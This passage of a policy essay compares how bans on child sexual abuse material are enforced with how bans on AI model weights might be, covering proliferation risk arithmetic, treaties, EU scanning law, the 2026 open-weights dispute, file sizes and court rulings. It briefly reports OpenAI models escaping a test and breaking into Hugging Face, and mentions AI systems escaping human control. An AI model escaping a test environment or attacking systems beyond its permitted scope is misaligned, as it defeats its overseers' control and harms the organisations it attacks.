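The formula gives every holder the same chance of losing access, but Peng complained that a ban would stop legitimate companies while bad actors kept the file. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 holders are harmless and that each of the other ten has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. Without a ban, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 65%. A ban that stops all the harmless holders and one of the dangerous ones removes more than 99% of the copies but lowers the risk only to 61%. The number of copies removed is therefore a poor guide to threshold harm unless one also knows who had them.

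Holders' chances of losing access may also be linked. If twenty groups that were certain to succeed with access all depended on the same host, a 90% chance of closing that host would leave a 10% risk that any of them succeeded. If each group instead had a separate 90% chance of losing access, the risk that at least one succeeded would be 88%. This favours MacCarthy's plan to work through a few large American companies, provided that their customers have not already saved copies. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation, the attempt to stop a technology from spreading, "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". A single chokepoint can fail, but when one surviving copy is as bad as twenty, relying on twenty separate chokepoints is riskier.

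Misuse can also be linked across copies. If one holder works out how to use a model for a dangerous purpose and publishes the method, *q* rises for everyone who still has the file.

The most doubtful assumption is that a holder who loses access never gets it back. Suppose instead that anyone with a surviving copy shares it with the rest. A ban with *p* = 0.9 then eliminates all twenty copies only 12% of the time, and otherwise all twenty holders end up with the file again. With *q* = 0.01, the risk is 16%, compared with 18% with no ban and 2% with a ban and no recopying. So if copies spread freely, one surviving copy can undo most of a ban's benefit, even when each holder is unlikely to succeed.

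*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to, gives reasons to take recopying seriously. Training a model already creates many copies of its weights on different chips, and nobody has found a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. If a developer had shared the weights with only a limited group, the authorities might still stop them from spreading, but it would be extremely difficult to check that nobody in the group had made another copy. Once thousands of people had downloaded a model small enough to run on unmonitored machines, stopping its use could become "effectively impossible".

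Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. Training one may take 10,000 chips or more, and a government can watch the few data centres that large. Running the finished model may take only a few chips, so if such a model escaped, governments would have to monitor even small computing clusters. That would raise the first of the five settings far beyond anything American law requires for CSAM.

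Finally, the formula covers a single period and keeps *q* fixed. If 0.01 is the chance of a catastrophe per holder per year, a ban that stops 18 of 20 holders keeps the annual risk to 2%, but over ten years the risk reaches 18%, the same as in a single year without a ban. During those ten years, *q* could rise if new techniques made an old model more useful to attackers, or fall if defenders prepared for it.

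### What a delay can buy

The risk depends on (1 − *p*) times *q*, so cutting *q* to a tenth lowers it as much as taking the weights away from nine holders in ten. Cutting *q* also works against holders the police cannot find or reach. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this approach. It argued that controlling which systems people develop, and how those systems spread, becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. It urged societies to also reduce the harm a given capability would cause once it had spread.

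A ban that is bound to leak can still give defenders time to prepare. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, builds her proposal on that idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner accepts that a single misuse of AI could be catastrophic, but she doubts that such a regime could work indefinitely, because matching any fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper after someone first reaches it. A capability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years.

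Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. A thousandfold fall would take more than six years at the slowest rate and less than two at the fastest. So even if a government destroyed every copy of a prohibited model, somebody else could eventually train an equivalent.

Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help power companies and other essential services improve their security. Toner says she is not an expert in these fields and offers these measures only as a sketch. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and can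 start preparing sooner by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner supports limited restrictions to lengthen the buffer, but objects to making it the main strategy to deny access indefinitely.

With a thousand holders, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe (*q* = 0.01 in the formula), a catastrophe is almost certain without a ban. If defenders use a delay to cut *q* tenfold, the risk falls to 63%, even if every holder eventually gets the file. If the ban also keeps the file from nine in ten of them, the risk falls to 9.5%. With CSAM, a delay helps even if nobody uses it to prepare, because taking a picture down for six months spares the child six months of viewings. Keeping a dangerous model out of circulation for six months also prevents any misuse in that time, but if nobody prepares, the danger afterwards is the same.

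The buffer may be too short to use. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay answering the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and widely available ones at "a few months, not years". Like Toner, they prefer strengthening defences, and they accept that restricting access might help for a while. But they expect that a government determined to maintain the gap would need ever wider powers, including control over open-weight models and over paid access to closed ones.

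On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was too capable at hacking. The Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company instead gave access to selected technology partners, under the name Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead. By the following month, O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 generally available and that some people were calling it "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". If they were right, the head start lasted only weeks, very little time to secure hospitals and power grids. However, GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so the buffer before anyone could download equally capable weights was longer than this comparison suggests.

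Even a long buffer helps only if people use it to strengthen defences. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the US government has a poor record of doing so, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. Toner admits that her strategy could fail if several new threats arrived at once or if the defences were too hard to put in place. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escaped human control.

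Barnett is more worried that governments will act too late. Nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, so by the time a government has clear evidence of danger, the weights may already exist and it may be unable to account for every copy. Acting before training would avoid this problem, but rival governments would have to let each other verify compliance, and he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept this today.

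## Agreement on whether the files should be banned

Nearly every government has promised to treat sharing child sexual abuse images as a crime. Police from different countries already work together against people who share them, though world leaders may be unwilling to let each other inspect their AI projects. The main global agreement is a protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child that covers the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography. The protocol took effect on 18 January 2002, according to the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child*. The United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 178 parties to it, almost as many as the 182 that have joined the convention on consular relations.

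The Lanzarote Convention is stricter but has fewer members. It has 48 parties, two more than the Council of Europe has member states, according to the Council's *Countering sexual abuse and exploitation of children*, and any country may join. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime also requires its parties to outlaw CSAM. By the end of 2025, half the members of the United Nations had joined it, signed it or been invited to join, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its own cybercrime convention, which includes an article on CSAM. More than sixty states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but it takes effect only after forty have ratified it.

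These treaties differ in what they require. The Optional Protocol requires a ban on possession only when the holder intends to distribute or sell the material, so a state can join it and still allow possession for personal use.

### A recent consensus

Until the late 1970s, few countries had a specific law against child sexual abuse images, and shops in Denmark and Sweden sold them openly. The first national bans covered making and selling the images. Bans on possessing them came ten to twenty years later.

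| Country | First specific ban on making or distributing | Ban on possession |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | 1978 | 1990 |
| United Kingdom | 1978 | 1988 |
| Sweden | 1980 | 1999 |
| Japan | 1999 | 2014 |

Possession was harder to ban because it meant punishing people for what they kept at home. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not punish someone for keeping obscene films there. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it allowed an exception for child pornography, reasoning that the images go on harming the child as long as they exist and that punishing buyers would shrink the market for new abuse. Japan's legislators gave owners a year to dispose of their collections before penalties applied.

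Countries still disagree about whether to ban sexual drawings of children. Japan's law leaves out manga and animation, whose publishers had campaigned against including them, while Britain made it a crime in 2009 to possess some such drawings. Countries disagree less about realistic computer-made images. According to the Council of Europe's *Technology-facilitated child sexual abuse*, the committees that oversee the Lanzarote and Budapest conventions confirmed in June 2026 that both treaties cover such images, even when no real child appears. However, both treaties let a state opt out of parts of that rule.

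Age limits vary too. The Budapest Convention normally protects everyone under eighteen but allows a country to set the limit at sixteen. The EU's rules on scanning, as reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law, let each member state set its own policy on consensual sexual activity between minors.

### What agreement does for enforcement

Because people agree that these images should be banned, the authorities get help that they would otherwise have to buy or compel. Companies check uploads against NCMEC's hash list though no law requires them to, members of the public report what they find, and foreign police forces join operations such as the one against Kidflix. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant kept the images, but they seldom have to persuade a jury that keeping them is wrong. No industry campaigns to repeal the ban. In Becker's terms, this lowers the cost of catching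 and convicting offenders, so a government can afford stricter enforcement.

Wide membership in a treaty does not guarantee this help. The Berne Convention on copyright has about as many parties as the Optional Protocol, yet many otherwise law-abiding people watch pirated films and few people report them. Help seems to depend more on whether companies, witnesses and jurors believe the files should be banned than on which treaties their governments have signed.

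Sexual pictures that teenagers take of themselves and send to a partner of the same age are a hard case for this explanation. In many countries they meet the legal definition of CSAM, but few people think of the teenagers as sex offenders. If the legal ban were the main reason police pursue CSAM, they would pursue these cases like any others, but often they don't. Since 2016, police in England and Wales have been able to record such a case as a crime and close it because formal action would not be in the public interest. Many American states have created lighter penalties for minors. A picture shared willingly between two seventeen-year-olds usually does less harm than a record of abuse, which would justify some leniency anyway. Still, these cases suggest that officials stop fully enforcing an existing law where people don't agree that it should apply.

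Agreement also doesn't make every company search, and most of those registered with NCMEC reported nothing in 2025.

### Agreement on the end, dispute over the means

Apple tried to search more widely and gave up. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compute a perceptual hash of each photo before uploading it to iCloud, and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. The phone would encrypt the result and upload it with the photo. Apple could read the results only after an account had about thirty matches, and an employee would then check the pictures and report the user to NCMEC. Apple estimated the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

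Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected, though hardly any disputed that the images should be illegal. They feared that a government could order Apple to add other pictures, such as political ones, to the list. Within weeks, researchers made unrelated images that produced the same hash. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Checking files on a person's own device is called client-side scanning. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a 2021 paper by security researchers who argued that it amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

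The European Union has had the same argument since 2022, when the European Commission proposed orders that would force companies to scan messages. EU privacy law normally forbids providers from inspecting private communications, so companies need an exemption even to look for CSAM voluntarily. A temporary exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. The EPP Group, the centre-right alliance in the Parliament, said the lapse created an "unprecedented online blind spot".

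The exemption returned in July after two attempts in the Parliament to reject it failed. The Brussels Times' *MEPs amend surveillance rules, online abuse detection faces stalled progress* reports that 314 members voted to reject a new version from the Council, which represents the member states, and 276 voted against rejecting it, but rejection required 360 votes. The Parliament amended the text to exclude messages protected by end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read, and a later attempt to reject it failed by 286 to 276. All the governments except Hungary's then accepted the changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Companies may now scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028, but a person must confirm a suspected case before it goes to the authorities, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches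 Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

On 2 December 2026, six days before the talks were due to end, negotiators were still divided over a permanent law. The Council no longer wants to force companies to scan, but both it and the Commission want to make the voluntary exemption permanent. At least nine governments would let companies look for new images and adults grooming children, as well as known files. The Parliament prefers compulsory searches aimed at particular suspects. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament insists on a judge's permission.

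The two sides had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, describes a leaked proposal from the Irish government, which chairs the Council, to remove the voluntary scheme's explicit protection for them. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists have also signed a letter against the scanning plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by Breyer (2026), a longtime campaigner against the plans.

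None of these people is defending CSAM. *Rethinking Safety-by-Design and Techno-Solutionism for the Regulation of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Leiser and Murray, 2025) calls the spread of the material "undoubtedly harmful" before criticising the EU for relying too heavily on technology to stop it. While the Council and the Parliament were deadlocked over scanning, they still reached a provisional deal on updating the criminal law against child sexual abuse (EUbusiness, *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*, 2026).

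### The dispute over weights in July 2026

With model weights, people disagree about whether the files should be illegal at all. The dispute intensified in Washington in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building the model through large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Stout (2026) writes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the alleged source was Anthropic's model Fable. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to the companies on it.

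Two days later, a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter defending open weights (Fortune, 2026). *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes prohibition. It argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be obtained by people who would misuse them. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories in early August, and Microsoft later put the number above 270. Google and OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not.

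Defenders of open-weight models had a good example from that month. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to study the attack with closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how the company instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The open model helped one victim in an emergency, but it doesn't follow that victims need every model to be open, since the developers of closed models could have given vetted security teams a version that would do the work.

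Uren opposes an outright American ban on foreign models but gives reasons to worry about them. The UK's AI Security Institute had found leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and people can quickly remove their safeguards. Uren expects open models to be capable of a similar attack before long. Amodei's main argument, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), is that release is irreversible. But The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity tests.

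Companies involved in the dispute have a commercial interest in its outcome. Axios notes that chipmakers such as Nvidia gain from every additional model that needs chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control. An unnamed source whom Axios described as close to the administration said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately seeking limits on Chinese open models. OpenAI's signature on the letter would not strictly contradict that report, because the letter doesn't mention China. The lobbying claims come from anonymous or second-hand accounts, and a company's financial motive doesn't make its argument wrong.

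Even people who want restrictions want them for different reasons. Kratsios and Bessent complained of theft, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. A ban on stolen models would cover a harmless copy but not a dangerous model that an American company had trained without stealing anything. MacCarthy's proposal to test models for danger would restrict the dangerous model and allow the harmless copy. Supporters of the two approaches could form a majority for "doing something about Chinese models" without agreeing on which files to prohibit.

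### Polls and failed bans

Opinion polls that seem to show more agreement than this are usually about a different question. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI that surpasses humans. It reported that 64% thought such AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. This is a view about developing a future system, not about publishing or keeping the weights of an existing one. A person could want such AI stopped and still run an open model at work. Another might fear it mainly because a few companies would control it, and favour open weights for that reason.

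Proposals to criminalize AI model weights themselves have so far failed. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a consultancy that the State Department had paid to study AI risks, urged the US government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences. The government did not do so. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them.

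In January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing AI technology developed in China into the United States. The bill used the penalties in export-control law, so on a plain reading a person who downloaded a Chinese model could have faced up to twenty years in prison, a penalty comparable to those for transporting CSAM. Congress has not passed the bill.

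The administration would find it hard to impose such a ban without Congress. Stout points out that an Entity List designation limits exports to the listed company but does not stop an American from downloading its model. The emergency law behind many sanctions exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could write a new law, but the law would need the support that Hawley's bill lacked.

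Advisers inside the government have also disagreed. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that the Commerce Department drafted rules on Chinese open models in summer 2025, but that colleagues who favoured lighter regulation blocked them. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August 2026 the White House told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from its new safety tests. The tests are the voluntary American programme closest to MacCarthy's plan, but they leave out the models that worried him.

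Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November the government restricted remote access to advanced American chips, but the files stayed legal. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the restriction as aimed at the training of Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were considering making companies name the Chinese models they used, hoping to embarrass them into stopping.

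### Policing without agreement

Even if a government passed a ban on weights, disagreement would limit how strictly it could enforce the ban. MacCarthy's ban depends on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which all signed the letter against prohibition. They would presumably obey an order to take down a named model. They are less likely to volunteer to search for retrained copies, so the government would have to require them by law to search, and check that they complied.

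Liability would be easiest to impose on developers who publish prohibited weights and on hosts that ignore a removal order. Prosecuting engineers for keeping a file they had downloaded legally would be harder, because it would depend on reports from colleagues, many of whom would see nothing wrong. Long prison sentences would also be hard to secure, because defence lawyers could show the jury that famous companies think such files should be legal. Fines would be more realistic. Officials would also need to avoid blocking models by mistake, since each error would help the campaign for repeal.

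Reach abroad may be the weakest of the five settings. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so an American ban would reach few people elsewhere until other governments passed their own. China might pass one for its own reasons. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models, and he doubts it will keep tolerating powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

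A moderate ban of this kind could still delay a model's spread and keep it off the main sites. But if many of the people holding the weights were dangerous, a ban would need very strict enforcement, which isn't possible while people disagree about whether the weights should be banned.

Opinion could change, as it did over possession of CSAM. Governments began with the conduct that was easiest to condemn, and a similarly narrow rule might win support from rivals in AI. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI backed laws requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, according to The Independent's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent AI-developed bioweapons* (2026). These companies disagree about open weights, but all accept that nobody should be able to order the ingredients of a biological weapon. A ban limited to models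 that had failed a trusted test for bioweapons risk, wherever they were made, would be more likely to win agreement than a ban on Chinese models or on open ones.

A serious attack might also change minds, though the Hugging Face break-in did not. Closed models carried it out and an open model helped to investigate it, so both sides found support for what they already believed. An attack that investigators could trace to downloaded weights would be harder to dismiss. But a consensus formed after such an attack could do more to prevent later releases than to recover weights already downloaded.

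## File size, storage and transfer

Prohibited files should be easier to suppress if they are hard to store and send, even where people disagree about the ban. This seems to make model weights easier to police than abuse material, but the difference in size depends on which files are compared. The usual comparison is between a photograph of a few hundred kilobytes (kB, thousands of bytes) and a leading AI model of a few hundred gigabytes (GB, billions of bytes), which is about a million times as large. Many abuse files are much larger than a photograph, and many models are much smaller than the leading ones.

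Videos made up more than two-fifths of the files that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025. A few minutes of video can take 50 megabytes (MB, millions of bytes), the same as 500 images of 100 kB each. If the 72,000 videos on the Kidflix server averaged 50 MB, which is only a guess, they took up 3.6 terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes). That is more than twice the size of Kimi K3, yet the site ran for three years.

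At the small end, the smallest model in a family that NVIDIA lists from the French company Mistral has 3 billion parameters. It would take up about 1.5 to 6 GB, depending on the format, which is roughly as much as a film. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose a cassava leaf with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. Adapters, including those people use to make abuse imagery, are smaller still. One with 50 million parameters might take up 100 MB, the size of a short video. An adapter needs a larger model to work, but if that model is legal and easy to get, the prohibited part is the small adapter file.

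### Calculating a model's size

Parameters take up nearly all the space in a model's files, so the size follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers choose how many bits to use for each parameter, and using more makes each number more precise but the file bigger. Moonshot AI's model description, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format. At eight bits to a byte, that comes to 1.4 TB, the same as 14 million images of 100 kB each. Downloading 1.4 TB takes about 3 hours at one gigabit per second (Gbit/s), the speed of a fast fibre connection, or 31 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), a more ordinary home speed.

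The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the published files on Hugging Face as 1.56 TB, about 11% more than the calculated size. Part of the difference comes from the 4-bit format, which adds an 8-bit scaling number for every 32 parameters and so uses 4.25 bits per parameter. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision.

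Willison also gives the sizes of two DeepSeek models in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* and *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, and of Hy4 Preview, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, in a post about it. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the first two numbers, and the download times assume the connection runs at full speed throughout.

| Model | Parameters | Published size | Bits per parameter | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
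|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| Hy4 Preview | 770 billion | 1.56 TB | 16.2 | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026) | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 4.2 | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July 2026) | 304 billion | 167 GB | 4.4 | 22 minutes | 3.7 hours |

File size shows how hard a model is to move, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do. Hy4 Preview takes up as much space as K3 with little more than a quarter of the parameters, because Tencent published it at about 16 bits per parameter. A law that defined dangerous models by file size would treat the two alike, and a developer could avoid it by publishing in a different format.

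### Where a terabyte can go

Almost any free service that accepts pictures will take a 100 kB image. A free storage account with a 15 GB limit would hold 150,000 of them, but less than 1% of K3. Large files are also expensive to send. If a host pays five cents per gigabyte, ten thousand downloads of one image cost it five cents in total, while ten thousand downloads of K3 cost it $780,000. A large host probably pays much less per gigabyte, but K3 would still cost it more than fifteen million times as much as the image.

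Compression can shrink weights, usually with some loss of quality, but even the smaller versions can be expensive for a volunteer to store. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a Hugging Face page for a compressed copy of K3, asks for donations and says that storage there "is becoming the main bottleneck".

Only a few sites can afford to distribute very large models, so people who publish such models depend on those sites. This makes a duty to check uploads more practical. Few uploads approach a terabyte, so a model-sharing site could have its staff investigate each one that does, while no social platform could do the same with its users' photographs. Size can also help a site find retrained copies of a prohibited model, which hashes miss, because retraining usually leaves the number of parameters about the same. The site would still have to test any model with a similar number of parameters, since harmless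 versions would be just as large.

A host can also disable a large model by removing only part of it. When Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, downloaded K3, the weights came in 96 files. The model needs all of them to work as intended, so anyone who found a few missing would have to get them elsewhere. If a host removes a few pictures from a collection of abuse images, the rest still harm the children they show.

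These advantages depend on which sites the law can reach. Moonshot's description of K3 links to both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a model-sharing site run by the Chinese company Alibaba. An American order to Hugging Face would not apply to ModelScope, and 35 hours is a short enough wait that people could still download the model from China.

Peer-to-peer sharing can avoid the need for a large host. Each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so no single company pays for all the bandwidth. Mistral released a model of about 87 GB this way in December 2023. But people sharing a file can usually see one another's internet addresses, and police already use those addresses to find people sharing CSAM. Police could use the same method to find people sharing a prohibited model while they were still sharing it.

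Once a model has been downloaded, its size is much less help to the authorities. K3 fits on a two-terabyte external drive, which costs little compared with the chips needed to run the model, and the owner can copy it to another drive offline within hours. Even the download may not stand out, because high-quality video streaming can use 7 GB an hour. At that rate, a household that streams for seven hours a day uses about as much data in a month as one download of K3. An internet provider can see how much data a customer receives, but if the connection is encrypted, it usually cannot see which file the customer is downloading.

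The downloader also has to take this risk only once. People who collect abuse images tend to return for new ones, and each visit to a site gives the police another chance to identify them. A person who wants a particular model can download it and use it offline for years. The police are unlikely to overlook a terabyte of weights on a drive they have seized for some other reason, but the size of the file does not help them decide whose drive to seize.

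### The hardware needed to run a copy

Any phone can display a picture, but weights do nothing until a computer loads them and runs calculations with them. Few computers can do this with the largest models. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a program for running AI models, recommends running the Kimi K3 model on eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight comparable AMD chips. The model "can barely fit" in a standard Nvidia machine with eight B300s, and it needs at least sixteen of the older B200s.

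The main obstacle is memory. Most of K3's parameters are in 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It needs about 104 billion parameters at a time, less than 4% of the total. But the next token may require different experts, so the chips have to hold all of them in memory for the model to run quickly. Eight B200s are too few because together they have about 1.5 TB of memory, slightly less than the size of K3's files.

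Renting the chips is much cheaper than buying them. Hyperstack, which has an interest in advertising the service, ran K3 at a discounted rate of $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. That is affordable for a small company and for many criminals. But renting requires an account with a business that takes payments and can be made to answer questions about its customers.

Most people who use K3 probably never download it. Willison reports that on the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. Their customers use an open-weight model much as they would a closed one. A government could order companies under its jurisdiction to stop running a prohibited model, and their customers would lose access at once. MacCarthy's claim that bad actors would have to go through an American company is most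 nearly true of a newly published model as large as K3.

A determined group could still buy its own machine. Eight chips are less than a thousandth of the number Barnett gives for training a leading model, and the equipment for K3 could fit in a company's server room, a university department or a rented office.

Smaller models need less hardware. On 29 October 2026, Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model, which has about 1 trillion parameters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that a compressed version runs on four B200 or B300 GPUs. In April, when DeepSeek published the first version of V4 Flash at 160 GB, Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, hoped that light compression would let it run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. A search for data centres would not find such a laptop, and its owner would not need to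 rent hardware.

### Growing models and shrinking requirements

The largest open-weight models have grown quickly. In April 2026, Willison thought DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was the largest yet, well above an earlier Kimi model's 1.1 trillion. K3 overtook it three months later. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reported that another Chinese company, MiniMax, was developing a model with 2.7 trillion. If a ban covered only the largest models, their growing size would make it easier to enforce.

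A ban on dangerous weights would have to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, and newer models often match older ones despite having fewer parameters. Large 4 came out three months after K3 and has little more than a third as many parameters. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well models carry out programming tasks, while K3 scored 21%. That comparison comes from Mistral and covers only one kind of work. The testing company Artificial Analysis also ranked the July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash above a MiniMax model with about 40% more parameters.

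Very small models can also be closer in ability to large ones than their sizes suggest. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* lists Artificial Analysis scores for Alibaba's Qwen models in 2025. A model with 4 billion parameters, which would take up about 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter, scored 43. One with 235 billion, almost sixty times as many, scored 57. These scores measure general ability, and a small model might do much worse at the specialised tasks needed for a biological attack. Toner's point about how quickly abilities reach cheaper hardware suggests that a gap on those tasks might not last.

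Large file sizes help the authorities most in the first months after a dangerous ability appears, when only very large models have it and defenders most need a delay. During those months, a government could require large model-sharing sites to check terabyte-sized uploads and companies that run models for customers to refuse prohibited ones. It would watch these few large hosts closely and make them liable for failing to check. File size is a much weaker reason to search individuals, because someone with a copy of K3 may own nothing more suspicious than an external drive until they try to run it.

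If a 2 GB model later gained the same ability, it would fit in the free accounts people use to store photos and videos, and run on an ordinary laptop. The authorities would then have to look for it in the same places as CSAM, but the companies that own those services would be less willing to help.

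## Lawful uses and the cost of mistaken enforcement

Companies would be less willing to search for a prohibited model than for abuse images, partly because most of the people they found with the model would have done nothing wrong. Hardly anyone has a good reason to keep an abuse image, and American courts relied on that fact when deciding how strict a ban on CSAM could be.

### Why abuse images have almost no legal protection

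Paul Ferber, who ran a Manhattan bookshop, sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. A jury acquitted him of promoting obscene material but convicted him under another New York law, which banned distributing sexual performances by children under sixteen whether or not they were obscene. Ferber said this violated his First Amendment right to free speech, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *New York v. Ferber* (1982).

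The justices' main reason for allowing the ban was the harm to children. The films were a permanent record of abuse, and selling them gave people a motive to make more. The usual test for obscenity did not help, because it depends on a work's effect on an average viewer and its artistic value, neither of which matters to the child in the film. The justices also considered what everyone else would lose under a ban. They called the value of such images "exceedingly modest, if not *de minimis*" (too small to matter), since a film-maker who needed the scene could cast an adult who looked younger. Because the harm so far outweighed the value, courts did not have to compare the two for each film.

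The New York law could in theory have applied to a medical textbook. The justices thought such cases so rare, compared with the law's proper targets, that judges could deal with them as they arose. But they required the law to define the banned images precisely, and prosecutors to show that the defendant knew what he was selling.

*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) concerned possession at home. Officers searching a Georgia house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film in a desk drawer, and the state prosecuted the owner for having them. Georgia argued that such films might lead people to commit sex crimes. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a state could no more ban possession on that ground than it could ban chemistry books because a reader might distil spirits at home. In a footnote, the Court said the government might have compelling reasons to ban possession of other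 kinds of recorded material, such as defence secrets.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Ohio could punish people for possessing child sexual abuse material at home. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of a boy or boys in Clyde Osborne's home, and he relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, which had protected the private possession of obscene material. The majority reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect children rather than control what Osborne thought, and that a ban would encourage owners to destroy their pictures. Ohio added that sellers had gone underground since *New York v. Ferber*, so pursuing only producers and distributors no longer worked.

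A government that wanted to ban model weights could use Ohio's last argument, but little of the rest. Training a model does not require abusing anyone, and keeping a copy does not prolong harm to a person depicted in it. The danger is that an owner may later use the model to commit a crime, and the justices rejected a similar argument in Georgia's case.

### Who may lawfully hold an abuse image

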